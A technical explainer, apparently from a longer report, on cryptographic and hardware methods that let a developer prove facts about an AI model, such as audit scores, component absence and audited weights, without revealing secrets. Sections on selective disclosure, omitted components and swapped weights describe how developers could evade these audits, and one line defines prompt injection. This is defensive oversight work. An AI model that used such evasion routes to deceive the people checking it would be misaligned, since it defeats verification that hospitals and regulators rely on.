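With a BBS signature, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, the developer keeps the signature itself hidden and shows a scrambled version, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the original. It can make a new scrambled version for every reader, so it doesn't need a batch of copies. Direct anonymous attestation hides a chip's identity in a similar way.

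Take a record with only two fields, a score s and a region t, both written as numbers. Let g, h₁ and h₂ be public elements of a suitable group. The record becomes

B = g · h₁ˢ · h₂ᵗ.

The firm has a secret key x. It picks a random number e and uses x to find the element A for which

Aˣ⁺ᵉ = B.

The signature is A together with e. To show the score, the developer picks a random r and sends

A′ = Aʳ and B′ = Bʳ · A′⁻ᵉ.

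Substituting Aˣ⁺ᵉ for B gives B′ = A′ˣ. The hospital can check this equation with the firm's public key, using an operation called a pairing. Only someone with x could have produced the original valid signature. The developer also proves in zero knowledge that it built B′ from some r, some e and a record with the stated score and a hidden region.

Since r is new each time, A′ is a random element, and two showings share only the fields the developer chose to reveal. Even the firm can't recognise its own signature, a property that salted hashes can't provide.

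Revealed values can still link two showings if they are fairly distinctive, such as a score of 91.4% or an exact expiry time. In the usual construction, a BBS proof also gets longer with each hidden field, so the firm should add dummy fields to hide the number of real ones, as decoys do in an SD-JWT. If the firm has signed only three records this year, a reader knows the record is one of those three. BBS also needs a kind of elliptic curve that many hardware key stores don't support, whereas SD-JWT works with the signatures companies already use.

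### Proving a score is high enough

The hospital only needs to know that Tern-2 scored at least 90%, not that it scored 91.4%. A *range proof* shows that a hidden number lies within certain limits.

In tenths of a percent, the score is 914 and the pass mark is 900. The developer makes a Pedersen commitment to the score, C = g⁹¹⁴hʳ, where r is random. Dividing C by g⁹⁰⁰ gives a commitment to the difference, 14. The developer then has to show that the difference isn't negative.

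The developer writes 14 in binary as 0001110, commits to each of the seven digits separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1, without showing which. The hospital raises the seven commitments to the powers 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, multiplies them and checks that the result equals C divided by g⁹⁰⁰. (The developer chooses the random values so that they add up.)

A failing score of 889 would give a difference of −11. Arithmetic in the exponent wraps around at a huge prime number, so −11 becomes a number with dozens of digits, which is too large to write with seven binary digits. Seven are enough for any passing score, because they can represent numbers up to 127 and the difference can't exceed 100.

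The developer must also prove that C contains the score the firm signed. With BBS this is fairly easy because the signed score is already an exponent. With SD-JWT the developer would have to prove in zero knowledge that it had computed a SHA-256 hash correctly, which takes far more work.

A range proof reveals more if readers can choose the limit. A score measured in tenths of a percent has 1,001 possible values, and each answer to "is the score at least this high?" can halve the number remaining, so ten questions are enough to find the exact score. Refusing to answer reveals almost as much as answering. The developer should therefore prove only that the score meets the official pass mark.

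If there is only one pass mark, a much simpler solution is for the firm to add a field called "scored at least 90%" with the value "yes". The developer can then show that field and hide the score. Mobile driving licences use the same approach to show that someone is over 18. This works in plain SD-JWT and is probably the better choice for Tern-2. A range proof is worth the added complexity when customers have different pass marks that the firm can't foresee.

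### When the firm withdraws an approval

Suppose the firm signs Tern-2's record in March, and in June a researcher finds that the model leaves drug allergies out of its summaries. The firm withdraws its approval, but the developer still has the March record, with its valid signature and the words "not withdrawn". The signed record shouldn't include the withdrawal status, because the firm needs to be able to change it later.

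Expiry dates also help here, but if records last a week, the hospital might keep using a withdrawn model for up to seven days.

A *status list* can be faster. The firm gives every record a number, called its index, and publishes a signed list with one bit for each index, 0 for valid and 1 for withdrawn. The record contains its index and the list's address, so the hospital can download the list and look up the bit. A list for a million records takes 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits for each record, the firm can also mark an approval as suspended, for example while it investigates the allergy problem.

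The hospital downloads the same full list as everyone else, so the firm can't tell which record it is interested in. If the hospital asked only about record 40,217, the firm would learn which model it uses. This works well if the list covers a thousand developers, but downloading a list that covers only one would reveal whose model the hospital probably uses.

Fett and colleagues mention a draft standard of this kind, the Token Status List, as a check that reveals little to the issuer, but they warn that the timing of requests can reveal information. If the hospital downloads the list each time it opens a session, the firm can see when it uses the service. The hospital could download the list at fixed hours, or the developer could fetch it and send it along with the record, since the firm's signature protects the list from changes. Either way, the hospital's copy may be out of date. If it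 accepts lists up to 24 hours old, it could keep using a model for up to a day after its withdrawal.

The reader of a record still has to see the index, and this causes several problems.

- **Linking.** The index is unique, so two readers who see the same one know that they have the same record. This undoes the benefit of a BBS signature. With a batch of copies, each copy needs its own index.
- **Counting.** If the firm hands out indexes in order, a record numbered 40,000 on 1 March and one numbered 40,600 on 31 March show that it signed about 600 records that month. Random indexes prevent this.
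- **Watching.** Anyone who has ever seen the index can keep downloading the list and find out when the firm withdraws the approval. If 6,000 bits change in the same update, they can also guess that most of them belong to copies of one record.

Replacing records often, each time with a new index, limits all three. The developer could also hide the index and prove in zero knowledge that it isn't on a list of withdrawn indexes, using the kind of absence proof the next section covers.

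### False values and convenient omissions

The auditing firm's signature proves that the firm wrote 91.4%, not that Tern-2 scored it. The firm may have tested a different set of weights, made a mistake, or reported a false score to keep a client. In each case, the hashes still match and the hospital's check passes.

Under the transparency laws, the signer would usually be the developer. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis *SB 53*, legislators met objections to the bill partly by removing independent audits, which were due to start in 2030. The law relies on penalties instead. A large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, but rises to $3 million for later ones. For a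 company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone may not deter it much.

Selective disclosure creates a problem that a full report doesn't have, because the developer chooses what to show. Suppose Tern-2's record had an eleventh field, "not for children's notes". The developer could show the approval and leave out the restriction. Both fields would be genuine, but the hospital wouldn't know the restriction existed, because the format hides the names of withheld fields as well as their values.

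The SD-JWT standard addresses a narrow version of this problem. It forbids issuers from making fields hideable that a verifier needs to judge whether the record is valid, such as the expiry date, and it requires verifiers to reject a record if anything they need is missing. The firm should treat limits on use the same way. If it writes "approved for clinical summaries, except children's notes" as a single field, the developer can't show the approval without the exception.

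The developer can also choose which records to show. If it paid four firms to test Tern-2 and three failed the model, it could show the hospital only the fourth firm's record. Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug trials, and many now require researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. A hospital could require the developer to log a commitment to each safety test before running it, and to account for every logged test when it shows a result.

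## Proving one fact about a component list: zkSBOM, VeriSBOM and TrustBOM

A hospital may need to know that a product doesn't contain a certain component, such as a library with a known flaw. The salted fields of an SD-JWT record can't show this, because any hidden field could contain the library. Three systems published in 2026 can prove a component's absence while keeping the rest of the list private.

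### Bills of materials for software and for models

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, usually with their versions, suppliers and licences. Developers build most modern software from existing components, as national cybersecurity agencies explain in *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials for Cybersecurity* (2025), so a flaw in one library can affect thousands of products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will require manufacturers to keep an SBOM that covers at least their direct components. They must be able to give it to the authorities but don't have to publish it, according to *ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026).

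An AI bill of materials also lists base models and datasets. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes fields including the parameter count, the size of each dataset, the sampling methods and the deployment platform. Publishing these would disclose much of Tern-2's release record. Software lists already have standard formats, such as CycloneDX and SPDX, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told CyberScoop that a G7 working group is preparing a software bill of materials for AI.

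### Why suppliers keep the list private

Cisco sends its SBOMs to customers on request and treats them as "proprietary and confidential". In *TrustBOM*, Nguyen, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) note that translation libraries in an SBOM might hint to a competitor that a company is entering a new market, and another cloud provider's toolkit might hint at a planned move to that provider. Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour (2026) add in *VERISBOM* that customers might use the list to go directly to a supplier's own suppliers.

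The US government's *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (NTIA, 2021) plays down the commercial worry, arguing that a list only summarises the components and doesn't expose intellectual property. That is fair for a program whose value lies in the developer's own code, but less convincing for a model, because the choice of base model and datasets is a large part of the recipe.

The security worry has some experimental support. Sorger and colleagues cite a study by Deng, Yang and Rushanan in which a minimal list that met regulatory requirements led to working exploits with a 77% success rate. According to Yuran's *SBOM Transparency v. Exposure* (2025), the researchers took the list of one real medical device, with identifying details removed, and used a language model to extract its known vulnerabilities and draft an attack plan, which they then tried in a software container. (Yuran runs the firm whose chief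 scientist led the study.) The result makes it plausible that a list saves attackers work, but the test covered a single device with no hospital network around it, so the 77% doesn't measure what share of devices an attacker could break into.

One response is to encrypt parts of the list and give each customer keys to some of them, as in the Petra system of *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025). But a customer with a key can see every component it unlocks, whether or not that component has a flaw.

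### How zkSBOM answers a question

A *zero-knowledge set* lets someone commit to a set and later prove whether any given item is in it, without revealing anything else, including the set's size. Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced the idea in 2003. One construction uses a tree with far more places than items. The owner finds each item's place with a *verifiable random function*, a keyed hash that comes with a proof that the owner computed it correctly. The owner proves that an item is absent by showing that its place is empty. People checking the proof don't have the key, so they can't work out which items the neighbouring places belong to.

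Sorger and colleagues use the example of a hospital on the morning when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the Java library log4j. To decide whether to disconnect a clinical system, the hospital needs a yes or no, not the whole component list. zkSBOM would give it that answer.

1. A tool lists the software's components. The developer sends the list to a separate service, the *operator*.
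2. The operator stores each component under its hash, picks a random seed and computes a commitment c to the set.
3. The developer repeats the computation with the same seed to check it. It then signs c and publishes c, the signature and the software's hash in a transparency log.
4. The hospital hashes its copy of the software, finds the log entry and sends the operator the flaw's public identifier, known as a CVE number.
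5. The operator looks up which versions of which components have the flaw, and returns a proof of presence or absence for each.
6. The hospital looks up the affected components too, in case the operator answered a different question, and checks the proofs against c.

The commitment contains no vulnerability data, so it can also be used to check for flaws discovered later. The log should hold only one commitment for each software hash, so that every reader checks against the same list. For Tern-2, which the hospital uses over the network, a hardware report would have to replace the hash in step 4.

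The operator sees the whole list and learns which flaws each customer asks about. But even a dishonest operator can't forge a proof, so the developer could apparently run the service itself without showing the list to anyone else.

### Four projects and 43,940 lists

Sorger and colleagues tried zkSBOM on one open-source project from each of four package ecosystems, Cargo (for Rust), Go, Maven (for Java) and npm (for JavaScript). The projects' component lists had between 233 and 2,308 entries. Each list contained one component with a known flaw, and none contained the packages affected by another flaw, CVE-2025-55182. All the proofs passed verification. For Apache Druid, a Java database with 522 components, the operator proved that a vulnerable version of log4j was present. CVE-2025-55182 affects eleven package identifiers, so proving that Druid contained none of them took eleven proofs.

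On a laptop, committing to 1,000 components took 0.27 seconds, making a proof took less than a hundredth of a second, and checking it took less than half a millisecond. The slowest operation, proving 1,000 components at once, took about 0.4 seconds. The paper also measures commitment time and storage on 43,940 real lists. The proof timings come from synthetic lists because the real dataset doesn't record which components have flaws.

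The prototype leaves out the signing, the log and the developer's check in step 3, so the tests don't cover the parts that protect against a dishonest operator or a developer with two lists. None of the three should add much time.

### What one answer reveals about other components

Package registries publish which packages depend on which, so a reader who learns about one component can infer others. Sorger and colleagues count three kinds of relation:

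- **Descendants** are the packages that a component needs, directly or indirectly. If the component is present, so are they.
- **Peers** are packages that go together, such as a plugin and its host. The npm package express-session works only with express, so a proof that express-session is present reveals express as well. A proof that express is absent rules out express-session.
- **Ancestors** are the packages that need the component. If only one package in the registry needs it, finding the component reveals that package too.

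The analysis assumes the reader has perfect download statistics. If package A depends on package B and both have exactly 100 downloads, the reader concludes that nothing else uses B.

Let D be the average number of descendants, P the average number of peers and a the probability that a component has a unique ancestor. The expected number of other components that a presence proof reveals is

(1 − a)(D + P(1 + D)) + aD.

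In the usual case, with probability 1 − a, the reader learns the component's descendants, its peers and the peers' descendants. If there is a unique ancestor, the reader learns the ancestor and everything else below it. For an absence proof, the expected number of other components ruled out is

(1 − a)(aD + P(1 + aD)) + a(1 + aD).

Here aD replaces D because a missing component rules out only those descendants that nothing else uses.

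The estimate of D comes from installing thousands of the most-used packages in each ecosystem, each in an empty project, and counting the other packages installed with each one.

| Ecosystem | Average descendants | Average peers | Others revealed by a presence proof | Others ruled out by an absence proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 120.10 | No data | 120.10 | 1.21 |
| Go | 51.21 | No data | 51.21 | 0.52 |
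| Maven | 21.38 | 0.65 | 35.78 | 1.00 |
| npm | 13.78 | 0.24 | 17.29 | 0.42 |

On average, an absence proof rules out fewer than two further components, while a presence proof reveals between 17 and 120. The Cargo test project had 466 components, so an average Cargo presence proof would reveal about a quarter of a list that size. The npm project had 2,308 components, so an average npm presence proof would reveal less than 1% of a list that size.

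The low figures for absence proofs depend on a, which the authors assumed rather than measured. They took unique dependencies to be about a tenth as common as peers, and the table's figures correspond to a = 1%. Without peers, the absence formula reduces to a(1 + D), which for Cargo is 0.01 × 121.1 = 1.21. If a were 5%, the Cargo figure would be about 6.

Sorger and colleagues call their results an upper bound because real readers have worse data and often can't tell which version of a package is present. But they count only what a reader can infer with certainty. A proof that express is present makes it more likely that express-session is also present, which can be useful to a competitor even without certainty.

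This leak comes from the answer itself, so a developer who answered truthfully without a proof would reveal just as much. The developer can reveal less by answering a less specific question. zkSBOM's presence proof names the exact package and version. If a flaw affects eleven packages, a more general zero-knowledge proof could show that at least one of them is present without showing which. That is enough for a hospital deciding whether to disconnect a system.

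### VeriSBOM: one proof about the whole list

Castiglione and colleagues prove a statement about every component at once, namely that each one comes from an official package registry and meets a policy, such as having no known vulnerabilities. Their system, VeriSBOM, uses two Merkle trees as *vector commitments*, which fix a numbered list and let the owner open one position at a time. The registry's tree holds a hash of each package's details. An auditor's tree has the same shape and holds a 1 for each package that meets the policy and a 0 for each that doesn't. A package's value is

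C(p) = L(p) × C(d₁) × C(d₂) × …,

where L(p) is the auditor's verdict on the package itself and d₁, d₂ and so on are its dependencies. A single 0 therefore spreads to everything that relies on the flawed package.

For each component, the developer proves in zero knowledge that it appears in the first tree and has a 1 in the second. *Folding* merges each of these checks into a running proof, so the final proof stays at about 13 kilobytes however long the list is. On an ordinary laptop, making the proof took 4.1 seconds for 11 dependencies and 13.6 seconds for 60, which suggests under two minutes for a list as long as Druid's. Checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second.

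The hospital learns that the list meets the policy but doesn't learn any component's name, so it can't use the registry to infer what else the list contains. The list's length may still leak, because Nova, the folding system used here, normally requires the verifier to know the number of steps. The developer could hide the length by padding the list with harmless packages.

VeriSBOM seems able to handle properties that change, such as known vulnerabilities, at least in part, although Sorger and colleagues write that it can't. When the auditor changes a 1 to a 0, the tree gets a new root, and a hospital that requires the new root will reject the old proof. Castiglione and colleagues simulated this case. However, any other change to the tree also gives it a new root, so the developer would have to keep making new proofs.

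A more basic problem is that packages can collide in the trees, because the placement rule hashes each name to one of, for example, 2²⁰ positions. With a million packages, about six in ten would share a position with another, so a real system would need far more positions.

### TrustBOM: a general proof machine

TrustBOM, by Nguyen and colleagues, proves only that a component is absent. It is meant for companies that buy software from each other and have different lists of forbidden components. The developer's build system hashes each component's name and version with SHA-256 and places the component at the resulting position in a Merkle tree with 2²⁵⁶ leaves, nearly all of them empty. It publishes the root on a blockchain, which serves as the log.

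When a customer asks about some components, the developer runs a small program that checks that the components' leaves are empty and belong to the published root. The program runs inside RISC Zero, a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The public output contains the root, a hash of the customer's question and the result.

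On a data-centre graphics card that rents for about $0.70 an hour, each component asked about added about 0.9 seconds to the proving time and 0.1 megabytes to the proof. Two hundred components took three minutes. By the paper's estimate, asking about all 6,125 Maven packages with known vulnerabilities would take 92 minutes and cost $1.07. At the measured rate, the proof would be over 600 megabytes, which is a lot to send to each customer. Judging by its own tests, zkSBOM could make 200 absence proofs in about 0.08 seconds on a laptop.

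The general machine is more flexible, because a new type of question needs only a new program. For example, a program could keep the item private and make the list public. Tern-2's developer could then prove that its record's hidden index isn't on the auditing firm's list of withdrawn approvals.

The tree as described has no salt, so outsiders can test guesses against the public root. Suppose a competitor knows every component but one from an older release and has ten million candidates for the last. Each guess takes 256 hashes, so a machine that computes a billion hashes a second could test them all in 2.6 seconds. Adding one long random name to the tree would prevent this without affecting the absence proofs.

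| | zkSBOM | VeriSBOM | TrustBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A component is present or absent | Every component is in a registry and meets a policy | The components asked about are absent |
| Time to make a proof | Under 0.01 seconds per component asked about | 13.6 seconds for a list of 60 | 0.9 seconds per component asked about |
| Proof size | 1 to 3 kilobytes | About 13 kilobytes | 0.1 megabytes per component asked about |
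| Who else may see the list | The operator | Nobody, if the developer makes the proof | Auditors of the build system |
| Whose honesty the answer relies on | The developer's | The developer's, the registry's and the policy auditor's | That of whoever runs the build system, with periodic audits |

### When the list is wrong

If the developer leaves log4j off the list, all three systems will produce valid proofs that nothing is wrong. Sorger and colleagues assume the list is honest, though they acknowledge that developers have an incentive to omit vulnerable components. Castiglione and colleagues also assume the list is complete. Nguyen and colleagues have auditors check each version of the build system, but they note that a developer could still pass every check and then deploy different software. Building the software and its list inside a TEE would make it harder to omit components or deploy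 different software.

An absence proof can be misleading even when the list is honest, because it applies only to the exact name checked. Java tools often add "?type=jar" to the end of a package's standard identifier. If the developer's list includes that ending and the hospital's query doesn't, the two identifiers have different hashes, and the hospital gets a valid proof that the package is absent even though it is on the list. To avoid this, both sides have to convert names to the same form first.

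### Proving that a model contains no forbidden dataset

All three systems were tested on ordinary software, so applying them to models is an extension. Suppose a court orders the withdrawal of a dataset of patient records, and the hospital wants proof that Tern-2 wasn't trained on it. The developer could commit to a list of Tern-2's datasets and base models and prove that the withdrawn dataset isn't on the list.

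The list has to come from a more reliable source than the developer's documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) uses lists generated by a tool that reads a model's public repository, including its description and licence. A proof based on such a list would show only that the developer hadn't mentioned the dataset. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces the list during training, and an earlier one, AICert, that uses a security chip to tie the dataset hashes and training settings to the finished weights.

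Datasets are also harder to identify than packages. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends listing identifiers and hashes instead of the data. That works for proving that a dataset is listed, but a developer who deleted one patient's records from the forbidden dataset would get a new hash, and could then truthfully prove that the original hash was absent.

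Committing to every document separately would make this trick harder, though changing one comma in each document would still defeat the method. A training set of a trillion tokens might contain a billion documents. At the speed measured for zkSBOM, committing to them would take about three days on one laptop and need about 780 gigabytes of storage. Proving that a million forbidden documents are absent would take about seven minutes. These estimates assume that the method scales linearly far beyond the 1,000 components tested.

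The developer may not have the full list, because Tern-2 started from Alder-72B, another company's model. If that company trained Alder-72B on the patient records, the records wouldn't appear among Tern-2's own datasets. Alder-72B's developer would need to provide its own commitment and proof. Nguyen and colleagues leave such chains of suppliers to future work.

Answers about models could also reveal more than answers about libraries. Hugging Face shows which public models are built on which others. If a model's component list includes all its ancestors, proving that a popular base model is absent also rules out every model built on it, possibly thousands.

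### Rebuilding the list by asking again

Each proof reveals only its answer, but a customer can learn more by asking repeatedly. zkSBOM limits this somewhat because customers ask about known vulnerabilities and can't ask directly about components without one. A service for models would probably have to accept any dataset or model name. Nguyen and colleagues exclude repeated questions from their formal guarantees and suggest request limits, identity checks and human review. They also recommend adding delays, since response times can reveal information.

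Capping the number of requests isn't enough if customers can ask about several names at once, because each question can then halve the candidates, as with a range proof whose limit the customer chooses. Suppose there are 50 plausible base models for Tern-2. A competitor asks whether 25 of them are all absent, and TrustBOM gives one answer for the whole group. Six such questions are enough to find the base model, and making the proofs takes under a minute.

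Customers can also pool their answers. TrustBOM stores finished proofs on IPFS, a file-sharing network, and records their addresses on the blockchain. If the files are publicly accessible, anyone can read the results of other customers' questions. The questions appear only as hashes, but a question about a single known package is easy to guess from its hash.

A safer approach is for a regulator or industry body to publish one list of forbidden datasets and base models. The developer publishes one proof covering the whole list and answers no other questions. With TrustBOM, a proof for 200 entries would take three minutes, and readers would learn only that those 200 items are absent. The regulator should add new entries in batches, because if it adds a single base model and the developer then stops publishing proofs, readers can guess that the developer used that model.

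## Audits run inside protected hardware: PAL*M and Attestable Audit

A component list shows what went into a model, but the hospital mainly wants to know how the model behaves, which it can't learn from a hash. Sadeghi and Stüble described this problem in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* in 2004, when computer makers were starting to put security chips on motherboards. When a computer started, the chip recorded hashes of the computer's software. It could then sign them for a remote party, such as a company deciding whether to send a film to someone's PC.

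To know which hashes to accept, that company would in theory have to examine every operating system at every patch level. Sadeghi and Stüble expected it to accept only a few mainstream configurations and reject alternatives such as Linux. The company would also learn exactly what software the PC ran, which would make the PC easier to attack. If the company had locked the film to one configuration, a routine patch would make the film unreadable.

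They proposed *property attestation*, which gives evidence that a system has a stated property without revealing its exact configuration. A property is an aspect of behaviour that many configurations can share, such as keeping programs strictly separate from each other. In the early form, a trusted third party evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate that it has the property.

An auditing firm could certify Tern-2 in this way, but the developer would have to show the firm its software and weights. The hospital would also have to trust the firm's signature, and Imamura points out that a signature doesn't prove that any inspection took place. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted people to be able to detect a dishonest certifier. They also imagined a machine that would determine its own properties, but thought this difficult or impossible in practice. More recent designs run the inspection as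 a public program inside a TEE, so that the hardware can attest to what the program did.

### Attestable Audit in seven steps

Imamura's design, Attestable Audit, uses two such programs, a builder and an auditor. The builder turns private source code into a runnable program and signs a record linking the two. This is called an *attestable build*, an idea Imamura takes from Hugenroth and colleagues. *Kettle* (2026), which presents a newer system of the same kind, contrasts it with a reproducible build, which the verifier has to repeat. With an attestable build, the verifier only checks a signature and some hashes, and trusts the hardware for the rest. That suits proprietary software, because the verifier doesn't have the source code needed to repeat the build.

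The whole procedure goes as follows.

1. The developer gives its source code to the builder and the auditor. The builder signs the hash of the source, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program. The auditor signs the same two hashes, the audit's settings and its verdict, along with the hash of any private supporting material, such as a formal proof.
2. The developer installs the finished program on its server.
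3. It sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The server sends an ordinary hardware report with the measurement of the running program.
5. The verifier works out the builder's expected measurement from its public release and checks the build certificate.
6. It does the same for the auditor and the audit certificate.
7. It checks that both certificates contain the same source hash and the same build-settings hash, and that the program in the build certificate is the one now running.

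If a developer audits clean source code and then installs a different program, the measurements in step 7 won't match. If the developer combines an audit of one version with a build of another, the source hashes won't match.

The builder and auditor have to be open to inspection, or the hospital would have to trust whoever wrote them. The compiler inside the builder has to be open to inspection too, because a malicious compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source passes every test.

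The certificates need no nonce because they record finished work, so the developer can use them for any number of servers. But if the chip maker revokes the firmware version under which the builder or auditor ran, the developer has to repeat the build or audit. Repeating an ordinary build may not produce an identical file, in which case the developer also has to reinstall the program.

Both certificates are *Confidential Computing Proofs*, a concept Imamura takes from Russinovich and colleagues. A public program inside a TEE checks whether a relation φ(x, w) holds between public information x and a secret w, and the hardware signs the result. For an audit, x includes the source hash and the verdict, and w is the source code. The reader learns that a suitable w exists, as with a zero-knowledge proof, but has to trust the chip and the program. In return, existing audit tools can run almost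 unchanged, using a small multiple of their normal computing resources.

Imamura's prototype audits Python code, not models. It checks a script's syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. The hardware then signs the findings together with the script's hash. Imamura reports that this produces a valid certificate, but describes no test of the builder or of the matching in step 7. A clean result from Bandit doesn't rule out a backdoor. Because Bandit normally prints the lines of code around each problem it finds, publishing its full output could disclose parts of a private script.

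### A private model behind a public server

Imamura also describes how the design would work for a proprietary language model on an open-source server. The weights are already a finished file, so there is no build step. The auditor runs on a machine with a confidential GPU, where it hashes the weights and tests the model. Imamura's example tests resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. For Tern-2, the certificate would contain the hash of the weights, the settings of the safety test and the score of 91.4%.

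The hospital can read the inference server's code and compute its expected measurements. The server hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in its hardware report. The hospital can trust that hash because it knows which code computed it. If the hash matches the one in the audit certificate, the hospital is using the weights that scored 91.4%.

But a model state also includes adapters and configuration. If the developer adds the hospital's adapter after the audit, the hash of the base weights still matches, but the model may behave differently. A new *system prompt* (standing instructions that the server adds to each request) could also change the answers. The auditor therefore has to test the complete combination the hospital will use, and both the auditor and the server have to hash all of it.

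The hospital also still needs a status list or a similar check to find out about a withdrawal.

### Auditing a model with a secret test

The year before, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presented a prototype that does audit a language model. It is a separate design, despite the similar name. It keeps the weights secret, and it also keeps the test secret so that the developer can't train the model on the questions.

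The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The developer then encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only an enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single overall score in a transparency log, tied to hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded the audited model and signs a record linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show this record to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

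The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in AWS Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but their price table suggests about 48 times, at $5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The lower figure seems to be for a CPU without an enclave, which cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

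To save memory, the prototype used a *quantised* model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, in this case four. The protocol lets a developer audit a quantised version and serve the full one, with a certificate showing that the quantised version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On MMLU, the quantised model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the full model on the GPU scored 58.9%, though the enclave also allowed the model less text at a time, which may explain part of the gap. The quantised model gave toxic answers slightly less often, in 2.4% of cases against 2.6%. A hospital with a pass mark of 90% should therefore ask for the score of the version it will use.

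### From Laminator to PAL*M

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs separate programs inside Intel SGX to attest to a model's training, its accuracy, its dataset's composition and individual outputs. The verifier keeps a list of which program may attest to which property. An outside certifier can add a signed statement that a test dataset is suitable, which the hardware can't establish. The models tested were small, with at most 14.7 million parameters, and ran without GPUs.

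*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) extended the approach to language models. Its prototype runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX and connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The prototype covers the following operations.

| Operation | What the signed evidence ties together |
|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | Hashes of the dataset before and after |
| Computing a dataset statistic | Hashes of the dataset and the result |
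| Linking two kinds of dataset hash | Both hashes of the same data |
| Training | Hashes of the architecture, settings, dataset, tokenizer and finished model |
| Fine-tuning or quantising | Hashes of the model before and after, the tokenizer, method and settings, and any adapter or dataset used |
| Testing | Hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and score |
| Giving one answer | Hashes of the prompt, model, tokenizer and answer |
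| Answering in a chat session | The same four hashes and one of the conversation so far |

To connect Tern-2's test score with an answer, the hospital needs evidence from both the test and the chat session. Each piece of evidence contains the model's hash, so the hospital can check that they concern the same model. This is roughly what the hospital would see and what would stay hidden.

| Item | What the hospital receives |
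|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | Hashes |
| Test questions | A hash, unless the test is public |
| Test score | 91.4%, or only a hash if the developer keeps the score private |
| The hospital's own prompts and answers | The text, with hashes that tie it to the model |
| Software in the virtual machine | A hash to compare with a reference value |
| Intel and NVIDIA components | The details found in ordinary hardware reports |
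| Training data and settings | Nothing |

If the developer also sends the evidence from fine-tuning, the hospital learns the base model's hash and could match it to Alder-72B. A developer that wants to hide the base model can leave that evidence out, since the hospital doesn't need it to confirm the score.

### Hashing data read in random order

Training programs usually read their data in random order, and large datasets stay on disk because they don't fit in memory. The disk is outside the protected virtual machine, so the operator could change a record after the program hashes the dataset but before it uses that record. PAL*M avoids this by hashing each record as the program reads it.

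An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a *multiset hash* instead, which multiplies the hashes of all the records:

H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q,

where dᵢ is record number i and q is a large prime number. Suppose q is 101 and the three records in a tiny dataset hash to 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101, whichever record comes first. If the operator supplies record 2 when the program asks for record 3, the program hashes the text of record 2 with the number 3, and the result changes. The prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it infeasible to find another dataset with the same result.

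The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For programs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree.

### What the figure of 11% leaves out

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Their baseline is a machine that already uses TDX, so the figure excludes any time added by the protected hardware itself. They also divide the extra time by the new total, which gives a lower percentage than dividing by the original time.

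| Operation | Original time | Time with PAL*M | Overhead as reported | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1% |
| Quantising Llama 3.1 | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% | 5% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% | 13% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% | 13% |
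| A single prompt to Llama 3.1 | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |
| Preparing part of a dataset | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% | 60% |
| Computing a statistic for a full dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% | 74% |

Here, the operations that use a dataset read it from disk. When the dataset fits in protected memory, the program can use one ordinary hash, and the overhead is much lower. Computing the statistic, for example, then takes about four seconds longer.

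Two results for common operations are slightly above 11% even by the paper's measure. The paper does not list the last three rows as common operations. A developer has to prepare a dataset only once, so the extra time for that step is probably tolerable.

Single prompts have a high overhead because the system hashes the whole model first, which took 27 seconds for Llama's 15 gigabytes. At that speed, Tern-2's 144 gigabytes would take more than four minutes. A server could hash the model once when it starts and keep the weights in protected memory, so customers wouldn't have to wait for it.

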